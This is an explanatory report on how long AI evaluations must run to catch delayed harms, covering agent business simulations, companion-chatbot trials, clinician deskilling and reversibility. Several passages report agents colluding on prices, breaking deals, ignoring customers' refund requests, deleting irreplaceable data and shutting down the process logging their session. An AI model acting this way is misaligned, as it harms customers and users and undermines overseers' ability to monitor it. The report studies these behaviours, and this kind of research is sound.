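In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported results from a version of the test in which agents run competing machines and can email one another. Claude Opus 5 had a higher average balance, $11,182, than GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3. The agents began to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It also paid customers only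 $8.54 in refunds over six runs. In one run, it reasoned that it could save money and tokens by ignoring refund emails, since there was no clear penalty.

Neither report gives the day each agreement broke down, so the results cannot show that this behaviour needs a long run to appear. But some of it cannot appear at once. For example, an agent can ignore a refund request only after it has sold something and the customer has complained.

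A test's length can also affect which model looks better. Slides from the AI Engineer conference (2026) chart several models' balances over the simulated year, and GPT-5.5 overtakes Claude Fable 5 only late in the run. A test that ended before that point would have ranked Claude Fable 5 higher.

Researchers have since built many similar tests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of online shops, a supermarket and competing vending machines. In *MerchantBench*, agents ran an online store for 365 simulated days, and the best agent finished with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. *YC-Bench* has an agent run a start-up for a year while the company's payroll grows and the effects of poor decisions build up.

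### How long current tests run

Most agent tests are far shorter than Vending-Bench 2, which runs for 2,000 turns according to slides from AI Engineer. The slides list about ten turns for tests of tool use such as τ-bench, about 30 for tests of general computer use, about 75 for typical coding tests, and about 175 for the hardest coding and science tasks. The slides promote Vending-Bench, so these figures may favor it, but the gap would still be large even after generous corrections.

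The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle is the *time horizon*, estimated by METR, an American research organisation. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The agent may finish the same work much faster or more slowly, so a time horizon of 16 hours does not mean that anyone watched an agent for 16 hours. In 2026, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were 16 hours or longer, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The time horizon also measures only whether the agent completes the task, and an agent can do so while causing damage along the way.

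The longest tests also tend to have the fewest runs. The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers, but solving the equation behind it exactly gives the 95% upper bound after n clean runs:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Test | Longest run | Runs per condition | Upper bound if all were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues' trading task | 74 steps, about 100,000 tokens | 20 | 14% |
| Menon and colleagues' trading task | 52 steps | 10 | 26% |
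| Vending-Bench 2 | One simulated year, about 2,000 turns | 5 | 45% |
| MerchantBench | One simulated year | 3 | 63% |
| YC-Bench | One simulated year, hundreds of turns | 3 | 63% |
| Emergence World | 15 days | 1 reported | 95% |

The figure for MerchantBench assumes that its 48 runs were split evenly across eight models and two ways of running them. An agent that got through five simulated years in Vending-Bench 2 without cheating anyone could still have a 45% chance of cheating someone in the sixth year.

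*AutoVend* notes that the business simulations judge agents mostly by how much money they make. The simulations were not designed mainly to find harm, and an agent that ignores its customers' refund emails scores higher because it keeps the money.

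## Which effects on users take weeks or months to appear?

Effects on users have to be measured in real time, whereas an agent can work through a simulated year of business in five to ten hours. The best evidence comes from two randomised trials from 2025, each four weeks long. Some effects, such as a stronger wish for AI companionship, appeared only in people who had used a chatbot repeatedly. Neither trial found that a warmer or more expressive chatbot worsened people's mental health or loneliness within the month. Studies that cover up to a year give more cause for concern, but their participants chose how much to use a chatbot, so it is hard to tell what caused the changes.

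### Setting the dose

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how talking regularly to an AI that behaves like a friend affects people. They recruited 2,028 British adults, who matched the population in age, gender and race, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second study, 1,506 other people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

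The dose in this trial was the strength of the chatbot's *relationship-seeking* behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. Written instructions would be the simplest way to set it, but users can get a model to abandon them. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

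Kirk and colleagues therefore used a *steering vector*. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in a series of layers. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = original activations + λv

Here v is the vector and λ is the dose. To find v, the researchers collected about 16,000 examples, each with a warm reply and a distant reply to the same message. They adjusted v until adding it made the warm replies more likely and the distant ones less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. At λ = 0, Llama-3.1-70B behaves as usual. The trial used five doses from −1, the most distant, to +1, the most relationship-seeking. Before the trial, 297 people rated the chatbot at different doses, and the relationship-seeking behaviour they perceived rose in proportion to λ. Asking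 the steered model to change its manner shifted its behaviour by less than a quarter of a point.

The trial randomly assigned each participant one dose, a topic (their emotional lives or British policy), and a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Differences between the doses are therefore effects of the vector. Some of these effects may come from flattery rather than friendliness, because the vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. On a sycophancy test, the model's score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used.

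### What a single session would have missed

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the warm, relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the distant, relationship-avoiding ones. By session 20, the difference was only 4 points, because people had grown tired of the warm versions and had come to like the distant ones more. The warm versions also improved people's mood more than the distant ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. Developers often train models on ratings of single conversations, and those ratings would overestimate how much users will like a warm chatbot after a few weeks.

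Participants grew more attached as the warm versions became less appealing. Every Friday, they rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. These ratings rose by about two points a week on average, and faster at higher doses. Meanwhile, their sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues relate this to addiction research, which distinguishes wanting something from liking it, because a person can come to want something more while liking it less.

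At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and that they could either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. The pay was the same either way, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. After a month of use, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as in the single-session study, which implies that about 28% said goodbye there.

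The table shows the difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions on a 100-point scale. The first row compares the first and last sessions of the month-long trial, and the other two compare the separate studies.

| What participants rated | One session | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 11 | 4 |
| How likely they were to seek AI companionship in future | 1.3 (not significant) | 5.8 |
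| Whether AI systems are really conscious | 0.9 (not significant) | 4.9 |

A one-session test would have greatly overestimated the lasting appeal of the warm versions. It would probably also have missed the effects on people's wish for companionship and their beliefs about consciousness. But participants in the single-session study answered those two questions a month after their conversation, so a single session may have had a brief effect that had faded by then. The month-long trial shows only that these effects had appeared by the last session, because it measured the wish for companionship only at the start and the end, and beliefs about consciousness only at the end.

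Other effects appeared early. By the end of the first week, people using a relationship-seeking version saw it as more of a friend and less of a tool, so a one-week trial would have found this difference. It averaged about 14 points and stayed stable for the rest of the month.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Testers therefore can't assume that an extremely friendly chatbot would produce the same effects sooner. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model behaved like Llama at a dose of about 0.28, not far from that peak.

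### One more person in 23

Averages don't show whether the same people were both enjoying the chatbot less and missing it more, so Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend for each participant. In 23% of them, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency may be forming. They then calculated the *number needed to harm*, the number of people who must be exposed for one additional person to be affected:

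number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The pattern appeared in about one more person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about four percentage points. It appeared in about one more person for every 11 when emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot were compared with policy debates with a relationship-avoiding one. The odds ratio that Kirk and colleagues report implies that the pattern appeared in roughly 27% of people who had the emotional conversations and 18% of those who had the policy debates.

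Nearly a fifth of the people who debated policy with a deliberately distant chatbot showed signs of dependency. That share is surprisingly high, probably because the method counts only the direction of each trend, not its size. It would include someone whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 while their enjoyment fell from 70 to 68. The pattern is a possible warning sign, not a diagnosis, and the difference between the groups is more informative than the share in either one.

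The timing of the sadness is also hard to interpret, because most of the rise came in the final week. Participants knew on the first three Fridays that they would talk to the chatbot again on Monday, but on the last Friday they were about to lose access to it. The rise may therefore reflect the approaching end of the trial more than a month of use, and people might have been just as sad if the trial had ended after a week. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning participants to lose access after one, two, four or eight weeks and comparing how sad each group is at the end.

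Another weakness is that participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Both drew on the same pool of volunteers, but people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who agree to a single conversation. This matters most for the results on goodbyes, which compare the two groups directly.

### No measurable harm to mental health

Kirk and colleagues also measured anxiety, depression, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month. The relationship-seeking versions made no detectable difference. Their estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect within the month was probably very small. But serious harm to a few people would barely change the average. If one participant in 100 had got worse by one standard deviation, the average would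 have moved by only 0.01 standard deviations.

The topic of conversation did make a small difference. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy group was better off, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations were a missed benefit rather than a direct harm. That interpretation relies on comparing two studies between which participants were not randomly assigned.

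Although the trial ran for weeks, its 20 sessions of five to ten minutes add up to at most 3 hours 20 minutes. A third of participants had also already used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, so the first session was not really the start of their exposure.

Four weeks of results also can't show what happens over a year. Attachment might keep growing, level off, or fade as people get bored. Most of the rise in sadness came at the very end, so extending the trend to later months would be a mistake.

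### People who choose to talk more

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other large trial, which also lasted four weeks. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

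The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse results, whichever condition they were in.

An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), reported that the voice versions left people less lonely and less dependent than text did. Those results came from an analysis that adjusted for the time each person spent with the chatbot, which is risky because whether people used text or voice affected that time. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16. Someone who spent six minutes a day on text was therefore unusually keen, while that much use was typical for the expressive voice. Comparing the two could make voice look safer even if it had no effect.

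It is also risky to conclude that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. The researchers controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month. If a woman's partner left her in the second week, she might become lonelier, see fewer people and spend her evenings talking to ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT did nothing to make her lonelier. Loneliness itself could also lead to heavier use. To test whether use is harmful, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to talk to ChatGPT for 30 minutes a day and the other half for five.

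The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and spent less time with other people, but Fang and colleagues note that a holiday or a change of season could explain both changes. They first measured emotional dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week. Any dependence that formed in the first few days would be part of the starting score and would not count as a change.

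*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did include people who used no chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with so few participants, the trial could easily miss a modest effect, and certainly one that affects only a small minority.

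A brief search found no trials from 2026 that lasted longer than four weeks, though some may exist. The evidence for longer periods comes from studies that followed people without controlling how much they used a chatbot.

### A year of surveys

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. The four surveys were four months apart, and 979 of the 2,149 participants completed them all (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents said they used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice about their lives.

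In Folk and Dunn's surveys, people who used chatbots more tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later, and people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more by the next survey. Because the use came before the isolation, this is better evidence of harm than a single survey could give, though some other change in people's lives could still explain both. Chatbot use predicted greater isolation when loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, but it did not significantly predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and advise against firm conclusions. Surveys four months apart are also too infrequent to show precisely when any effect began.

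*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who regularly used Character.AI, a companion app where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to be using it intensively, and for companionship, a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for their well-being at the start.

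The association is very small. A one standard deviation increase in how intensively people first used the service corresponded, through continued use, to a drop of about 0.03 standard deviations in later well-being. The order of events is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbot use displaces time with other people, which then lowers well-being. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use and well-being it is supposed to link. Unhappy people might equally well see their friends less and turn to a chatbot instead.

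The study also began too late to observe the first effects. Everyone had used Character.AI for more than a month before the first survey, and half had used it for more than a year. Anyone who left after a bad experience in the first two weeks was never in the sample, as with the "healthy survivors" in drug studies. Of those who took part, 63% did not return. Those who returned had used the service less intensively at the start and had reported lower well-being than those who dropped out. Zhang and colleagues corrected for differences like these but could not correct for anything they hadn't measured, such as a personal crisis that led someone to drop out.

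Researchers can also use existing records. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 Reddit users who had mentioned Replika, a companion app. The researchers compared each person's posts in the year before the first mention with those in the year after, and with posts by similar users. After the first mention, Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups.

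The university presents this as some of the first long-term causal evidence, but the study doesn't rule out other causes. The researchers also interviewed 18 users, who often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a break-up. Someone who starts using Replika after a break-up might well have written sadder posts over the following year even without it, and matching people on their earlier posts may not account for such a recent event. The first mention may also come long after the first use, so it is a poor starting point for measuring onset time.

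### Losing a skill

AI can also affect what people can do without it. This effect is especially easy to miss because testers normally measure how well people perform with the AI's help.

Doctors perform a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system was on some days and off others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared the doctors' unassisted examinations in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after.

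Before AI was introduced, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations, compared with 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The difference is six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had been in practice for an average of about 28 years. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the drop was mainly in less advanced growths.

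The drop may have other causes. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed between the two periods, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The workload also seems to have increased. The study includes 795 examinations from before the system arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, counting those with and without AI but excluding the first 100 at each clinic. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

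Even if AI caused the decline, the study doesn't show how quickly it happened. Budzyń and colleagues excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic so that doctors could get used to the system, which removed the earliest evidence, and they combined the rest of the three months into one figure. The doctors might have started to search less carefully within days, or lost skill gradually. The data are too sparse to trace the decline for individual doctors, who averaged about 34 unassisted examinations each after the system arrived.

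However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results on AI-assisted colonoscopy "a reassuring signal". A trial could help settle the disagreement by randomly assigning doctors, rather than days, to work with or without AI, and testing all of them without it every month. This could show whether unassisted skill declines, and after how many months.

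## What difference does it make whether the harm can be reversed?

If the Polish doctors did lose skill while working with AI, they might or might not regain it after a few months without the system. Whether a harm reverses affects how long a test must run and how often testers must measure.

### Harms that level off and harms that accumulate

Suppose that a companion app keeps some of its users awake at night. Each day, 2% of the users who sleep well begin to sleep badly, and 20% of those who sleep badly recover. If Pₜ is the share of users sleeping badly on day t, then

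Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + 0.02(1 − Pₜ) − 0.20Pₜ

The share stops growing when recoveries match new cases. This happens when 0.02(1 − P) = 0.20P, or P ≈ 9%. If a is the daily chance of onset and r is the daily chance of recovery, the share affected on day t is

Pₜ = a/(a + r) × [1 − (1 − a − r)ᵗ]

The table shows the share of users affected when onset stays at 2% a day and the rate of recovery varies.

| Day | 20% recover each day | 1% recover each day | Nobody recovers |
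|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 13% | 13% |
| 14 | 9% | 23% | 25% |
| 30 | 9% | 40% | 45% |
| 90 | 9% | 62% | 84% |

A 14-day test gives nearly the same figure as a 90-day test if recovery is fast, but it finds less than a third of the cases that will exist by day 90 if there is no recovery. A 14-day test also can't distinguish a permanent harm from one that takes months to fade, because the last two columns are still almost the same at day 14. The share gets 95% of the way to its final level after about 3/(a + r) days, which is roughly two weeks with fast recovery, 100 days with slow recovery and 150 days with none.

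Two weeks is not long enough for every reversible harm, because the formula assumes a constant hazard. If the app disturbed nobody's sleep before day 60, the share of users affected would stay at zero for two months and look stable. A steady 9% can also hide how many users have had the problem at some point, which by day 90 is 84%, whether or not they recovered. A reversible sleep problem can also cause permanent harm, for example if a user falls asleep at the wheel and crashes.

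### How often to check

Testers can easily miss a short-lived harm between measurements. Suppose that an episode lasts three days and testers check every seven. They catch it only if it starts in the three days before a check. If episodes are equally likely to start at any time, the probability is 3/7, or about 43%. For an episode that lasts d days and checks that are s days apart, the chance of catching it is d/s, or 100% if s is no longer than d. To catch a share q of episodes, testers therefore need

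s ≤ d/q

Catching 90% of three-day episodes takes a check every 3.3 days, and catching all of them takes one every three days.

Real episodes of harm vary in length. If they last three days on average and have the same chance of ending at any moment, weekly checks catch about 39% of them, and catching 90% requires a check about every 15 hours. The episodes that testers catch also tend to be longer, which makes the harm look more persistent than it is. Testers should therefore space checks according to the shortest episode that matters, not the average one. They should also vary the timing, since a survey sent every Friday may never catch a problem that occurs on Sunday nights.

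A single measurement at the end of a 90-day test has about a 3% chance of catching one three-day episode, but it would find every case of a permanent harm. Testers would still want earlier checks to learn when the harm began and to end the exposure sooner.

### Recovery periods in animal studies

The sleep example assumes that people can recover while still using the app. Many harms fade only after exposure stops, so some animal studies include a recovery period. Researchers stop giving the drug to some of the animals and keep them alive for a while before examining their organs.

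In 2000, ICH listed potential reversibility among the things that animal studies should describe. The 2009 revision added the words "when appropriate", which FDA's *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2013) explains. It says companies should assess reversibility when a drug causes severe harm in animals that could also matter for patients. This may not require a recovery period, because pathologists can sometimes predict recovery from the extent of the damage, the organ's ability to regenerate and experience with similar drugs. The animals also don't have to recover completely, as long as the damage is receding and there is good reason to expect full recovery.

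If pathologists can't predict whether a harm will reverse, FDA generally expects a recovery period when the harm is severe and occurs at up to about ten times patients' exposure, or when doctors could detect it only at an advanced stage, when they would expect a serious loss of organ function. A company can usually do without a recovery period if doctors could easily spot the harm before it became severe. If a drug harmed animals in a six-month study but not in a three-month one, a three-month human trial can generally go ahead without recovery data.

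These criteria all start from harm that researchers saw during dosing, so they give no reason to keep watching animals that seemed healthy. But some harms first appear after exposure ends. The body can adapt to a substance, as when a regular coffee drinker gets a headache on a day without caffeine. Exposure can also hide a harm, as when AI assistance masks a doctor's loss of skill. Other harms, such as some cancers, take years to develop.

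### What a new conversation clears

The simplest way to end an AI system's exposure is to start a new conversation with an empty context. This clears drift caused by earlier messages, though a reminder can sometimes reduce that drift without a restart. Restarting doesn't erase what the system has stored elsewhere or undo what it has done there.

| Where the change is | Does a new conversation clear it? | What might undo it |
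|---|---|---|
| Text of the conversation | Yes | A new conversation |
| Saved memory | No | Deleting the bad entries or restoring an earlier copy |
| Files and databases | No | A backup, if there is one |
| Sent messages and published pages | No | A correction or deletion, though copies may survive |
| Weights retrained on bad data | No | Returning to an earlier version of the model |
| A user's habits, beliefs or skills | No | Time, help or practice, if anything |

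Backups help only if a company notices the problem before it deletes the last clean copy. Suppose it keeps copies of an agent's memory for 30 days, and an error stored on day 1 first causes trouble on day 40. By then every remaining copy contains the error, so a late-onset harm that was reversible at first can become irreversible before anyone knows about it.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts chatbots, whose users can notice a wrong answer and discard it, with agents, whose actions persist after the conversation. An agent's early action can also make later damage harder to repair, for example if it deletes a backup before damaging the original. But the contrast is too sharp, because people also act on what chatbots tell them, and discarding the advice does not undo the harm to a patient who has already taken a dangerous dose.

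When an action is irreversible, a single mistake can cause lasting harm, however well the agent behaves afterwards. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied agents that broke a safety rule set many turns earlier, although nobody had tried to mislead them. The violation rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5. They also show mathematically that a violation eventually becomes certain if the hazard does not fall fast enough. For example, if the hazard is 1/100 at the first step, 1/200 at the second, 1/300 at the third and so on, its sum grows without limit, so the share of runs without a violation approaches zero. However, half the runs would have gone wrong only after about 10³⁰ steps. Testers therefore cannot use this result to decide how long to run a test unless they also measure the hazard.

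As part of their defence, Shen and colleagues propose checking each action before the agent carries it out. If an action is irreversible, a check even one minute later can only detect the damage.

### Damage in successful runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* includes a safety audit of its 2,518 agent runs. The runs averaged between 10 and 33 steps, depending on the type of task, and some were as long as 200. A keyword search flagged suspicious actions. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read each whole run and judged whether the action was necessary, whether it was reversible and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk. A second model made the same judgements.

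Gemini flagged 65 unsafe actions, most of which overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. It judged all of them unnecessary and 75% irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. In one run that counted as solved, an agent that had run out of disk space cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. In another run that counted as solved, an agent shut down the process that was recording its session, so the log of that session was incomplete.

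Between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs (0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. At those rates, a company whose agents successfully completed 100 similar tasks a day would suffer such damage from about twice a week to about once a day.

Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the context was filling up and agents cleared files or freed resources to keep going. Shorter tests would miss these cases. But the study does not report how the risk changed from step to step, so testers cannot use it to decide how long a test should run.

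The labels on individual steps show why a final check can miss the damage. In coding tasks, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In the two-state model, these rates correspond to 3% onset and 60% recovery per step, so the share of wrong steps would level off at about 5% within a few steps. Agents seem to return to correct steps quickly, but a correct step does not necessarily repair an earlier mistake. A deleted directory stays deleted even if every later command is correct. About 84% of failed coding and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct.

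These figures are provisional because the preprint contains placeholders. It also claims that a keyword search alone would miss 77% of the unsafe actions, which is hard to reconcile with using such a search to find them. The true rate could be higher, since the AI judges that the researchers tested found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the failed coding and computer-use runs. But most of the runs came from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer agents may take fewer unsafe actions.

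### When people stop using a chatbot

Researchers have to take the chatbot away to find out whether its effects on users reverse. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either one day or 14 days, with a browser extension blocking the most common services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. That group also reported more social interactions each day, and the difference grew over the two weeks, so a study of a few days would have underestimated it.

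Two weeks after the block ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the block. A study without a follow-up would have missed both. But the follow-up did not measure a full return to earlier levels of AI use. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less than the one-day group, though the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

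The study has other weaknesses. By the end of the block, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, and could earn $80 for 14 days but less than $6 for one, so expectations or the money may have influenced their answers.

The results suggest that some of AI's effect on loneliness can reverse within two weeks. They are weak evidence about dependence, because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity and all of them were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who felt unable to go two weeks without an AI companion would not have taken part. The benefit of giving up AI was larger for people who had held their accounts for longer, but not for those who used AI more each day. This would fit a harm that depends on months of exposure rather than the amount of daily use, though people who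 signed up early may differ in other ways.

Losing an AI companion can be harmful in itself. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 shutdowns, restrictions and other changes on 19 platforms. They compared posts in the platforms' Reddit communities after each change with predictions based on earlier posts and other communities. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. But unless users had lost access completely, the researchers included a change only if it had already provoked a documented negative reaction, which probably makes the average change look more harmful than it is. The posts also don't show how people who stayed silent fared.

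In one of the changes, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Users quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) mourned GPT-4o as a friend, and one regretted not getting to say goodbye. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily restored the model for paying users and later announced that developers would lose access in February 2026. If researchers had followed the same people through these changes, they could have checked whether distress faded when the model returned and came back when it disappeared. Doctors use the same reasoning when a patient stops taking a suspect drug and later resumes it.

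In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), some people who had left AI partners said that their loneliness returned, and some went back to the AI. These accounts are hard to interpret because the loneliness may be a withdrawal effect or an earlier loneliness that the companion had been relieving. Withdrawal would temporarily raise loneliness above its original level, while the earlier loneliness would return to that level and stay there. To tell the difference, researchers need to measure loneliness before a person first uses a companion and several times after they stop.

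The four-week trials cannot show whether the harm can be reversed. Kirk and colleagues measured people's sadness as they parted from the chatbot but not weeks later, and Fang and colleagues did not measure dependence before the trial.

### Correcting a harm after release

Suppose a company tests an app for 20 days, finds no harm and releases it to a million people at once. From day 30, each user has a 0.1% daily chance of harm. The company notices ten days later and withdraws the app. If 20% of affected users recover each day, about 4,400 people are affected at that point and only about 200 two weeks later. If the harm is permanent, about 10,000 people are affected and withdrawing the app helps none of them. A 40-day test with 1,000 volunteers would almost certainly have revealed the problem, but it would also have harmed about ten of them.

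A company can justify a shorter test for a reversible harm if it can detect the harm quickly and end exposure safely. Ending exposure safely can be difficult with companion apps, because taking them away can cause distress. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced users' feelings of loss, but in 20 of the 30 cases they collected, companies gave no adequate notice. If a harm is irreversible, the company needs to limit use to the length of time it has tested or, before a wide release, test the system for as long as people will use it.

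Some irreversible actions can be made reversible. An agent can move files to a bin instead of deleting them, or hold outgoing emails for an hour so that someone can stop them. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the problem, so an hour's hold would not help with a leak that nobody notices for three weeks.

Testers can also run an agent on a disposable copy of a company's files, so that if it deletes a database, they only need to make another copy. A long trial with people lacks this protection, though testers can keep the group small and check on it often. If the harm is permanent, some volunteers may suffer it to spare many more users.

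## Can a shorter test stand in for a long one?

Long tests delay products, and long trials with people may harm some of the volunteers, so testers have good reasons to look for shortcuts. They can raise the dose, start from an existing history, extrapolate from short runs, look for an early marker, or speed up the clock. Each works for some kinds of delayed harm, but testers can usually confirm that a shortcut works only by comparing its results with those of completed long tests.

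### A higher dose for less time

During the First World War, the German chemist Fritz Haber used a simple formula to compare poison gases. Witschi (1999), in *Some Notes on the History of Haber’s Law*, traces its origins:

C × T = constant

Under *Haber's rule*, the harm from a gas depends on its concentration, C, multiplied by the time an animal breathes it, T. Haber put the lethal product for phosgene in cats at 450, with C in milligrams per cubic metre and T in minutes. A cat should therefore die after one minute at 450 milligrams or ten minutes at 45. If the rule always held, toxicologists could replace a 100-day study with a ten-day study at ten times the dose.

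The rule that equal total doses do equal harm sometimes holds over long periods. In a 1948 study, rats that ate butter yellow, a dye that causes liver cancer, developed tumours after 34 days at 150 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and after 350 days at 15 milligrams, so the total dose was almost the same. Druckrey, who ran the study, argued that the rule requires irreversible damage, so that each day's damage adds to the last. But at 5 milligrams a day, tumours appeared after 705 days, when the rats had eaten about a third less dye in total. Predictions based on the shorter tests would have underestimated the danger of a small daily dose over a lifetime.

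Hydrogen cyanide breaks the rule in the other direction. In experiments by Haber's colleague Ferdinand Flury, a cat died after two minutes at 500 milligrams per cubic metre, a product of 1,000. At 150 milligrams, a cat survived for 40 minutes, a product of 6,000, because the body can break down cyanide that arrives slowly. A short test at a high concentration would therefore exaggerate the danger of a low one. The result can also depend on what researchers measure. Ozone's effect on protein in the lungs followed the rule, but its effect on cell renewal in the airways depended more on concentration than on time.

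Sánchez-Bayo and Tennekes (2020), in *Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids*, use a more general formula:

C × tⁿ = constant

To make a test m times shorter, researchers have to multiply the dose by mⁿ. If n is 1 (Haber's rule), a test a tenth as long needs ten times the dose. If n is 2, it needs 100 times the dose, and a test that used only ten times the dose would miss the harm because it would end about a third of the way to the onset time.

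For neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides, n was typically between 1.2 and 2.5 in tests on freshwater animals. In young mayflies, the concentration of one neonicotinoid that killed half the insects in a day was at least 187 times the concentration that killed half in 28 days. Haber's rule predicts a ratio of 28.

Honeybee studies show how hard it is to choose the right dose for a shorter test. *Time-to-death approach to reveal chronic and cumulative toxicity of a fungicide* reports harm that the standard ten-day test did not reveal. For another pesticide, *Long-term field-realistic exposure to a next-generation pesticide, flupyradifurone, impairs honey bee behaviour* found no significant departure from Haber's rule. The estimate of n was 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.49). Across that interval, a test a tenth as long could need from five to 31 times the original dose.

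Sánchez-Bayo and Tennekes recommend estimating n by testing several doses and recording the effects repeatedly, for example after 1, 2, 4, 7, 14 and 21 days. The tests at lower doses still have to run for a long time, so a shorter test can't replace the long one for the first product of its kind.

### What counts as a dose for AI?

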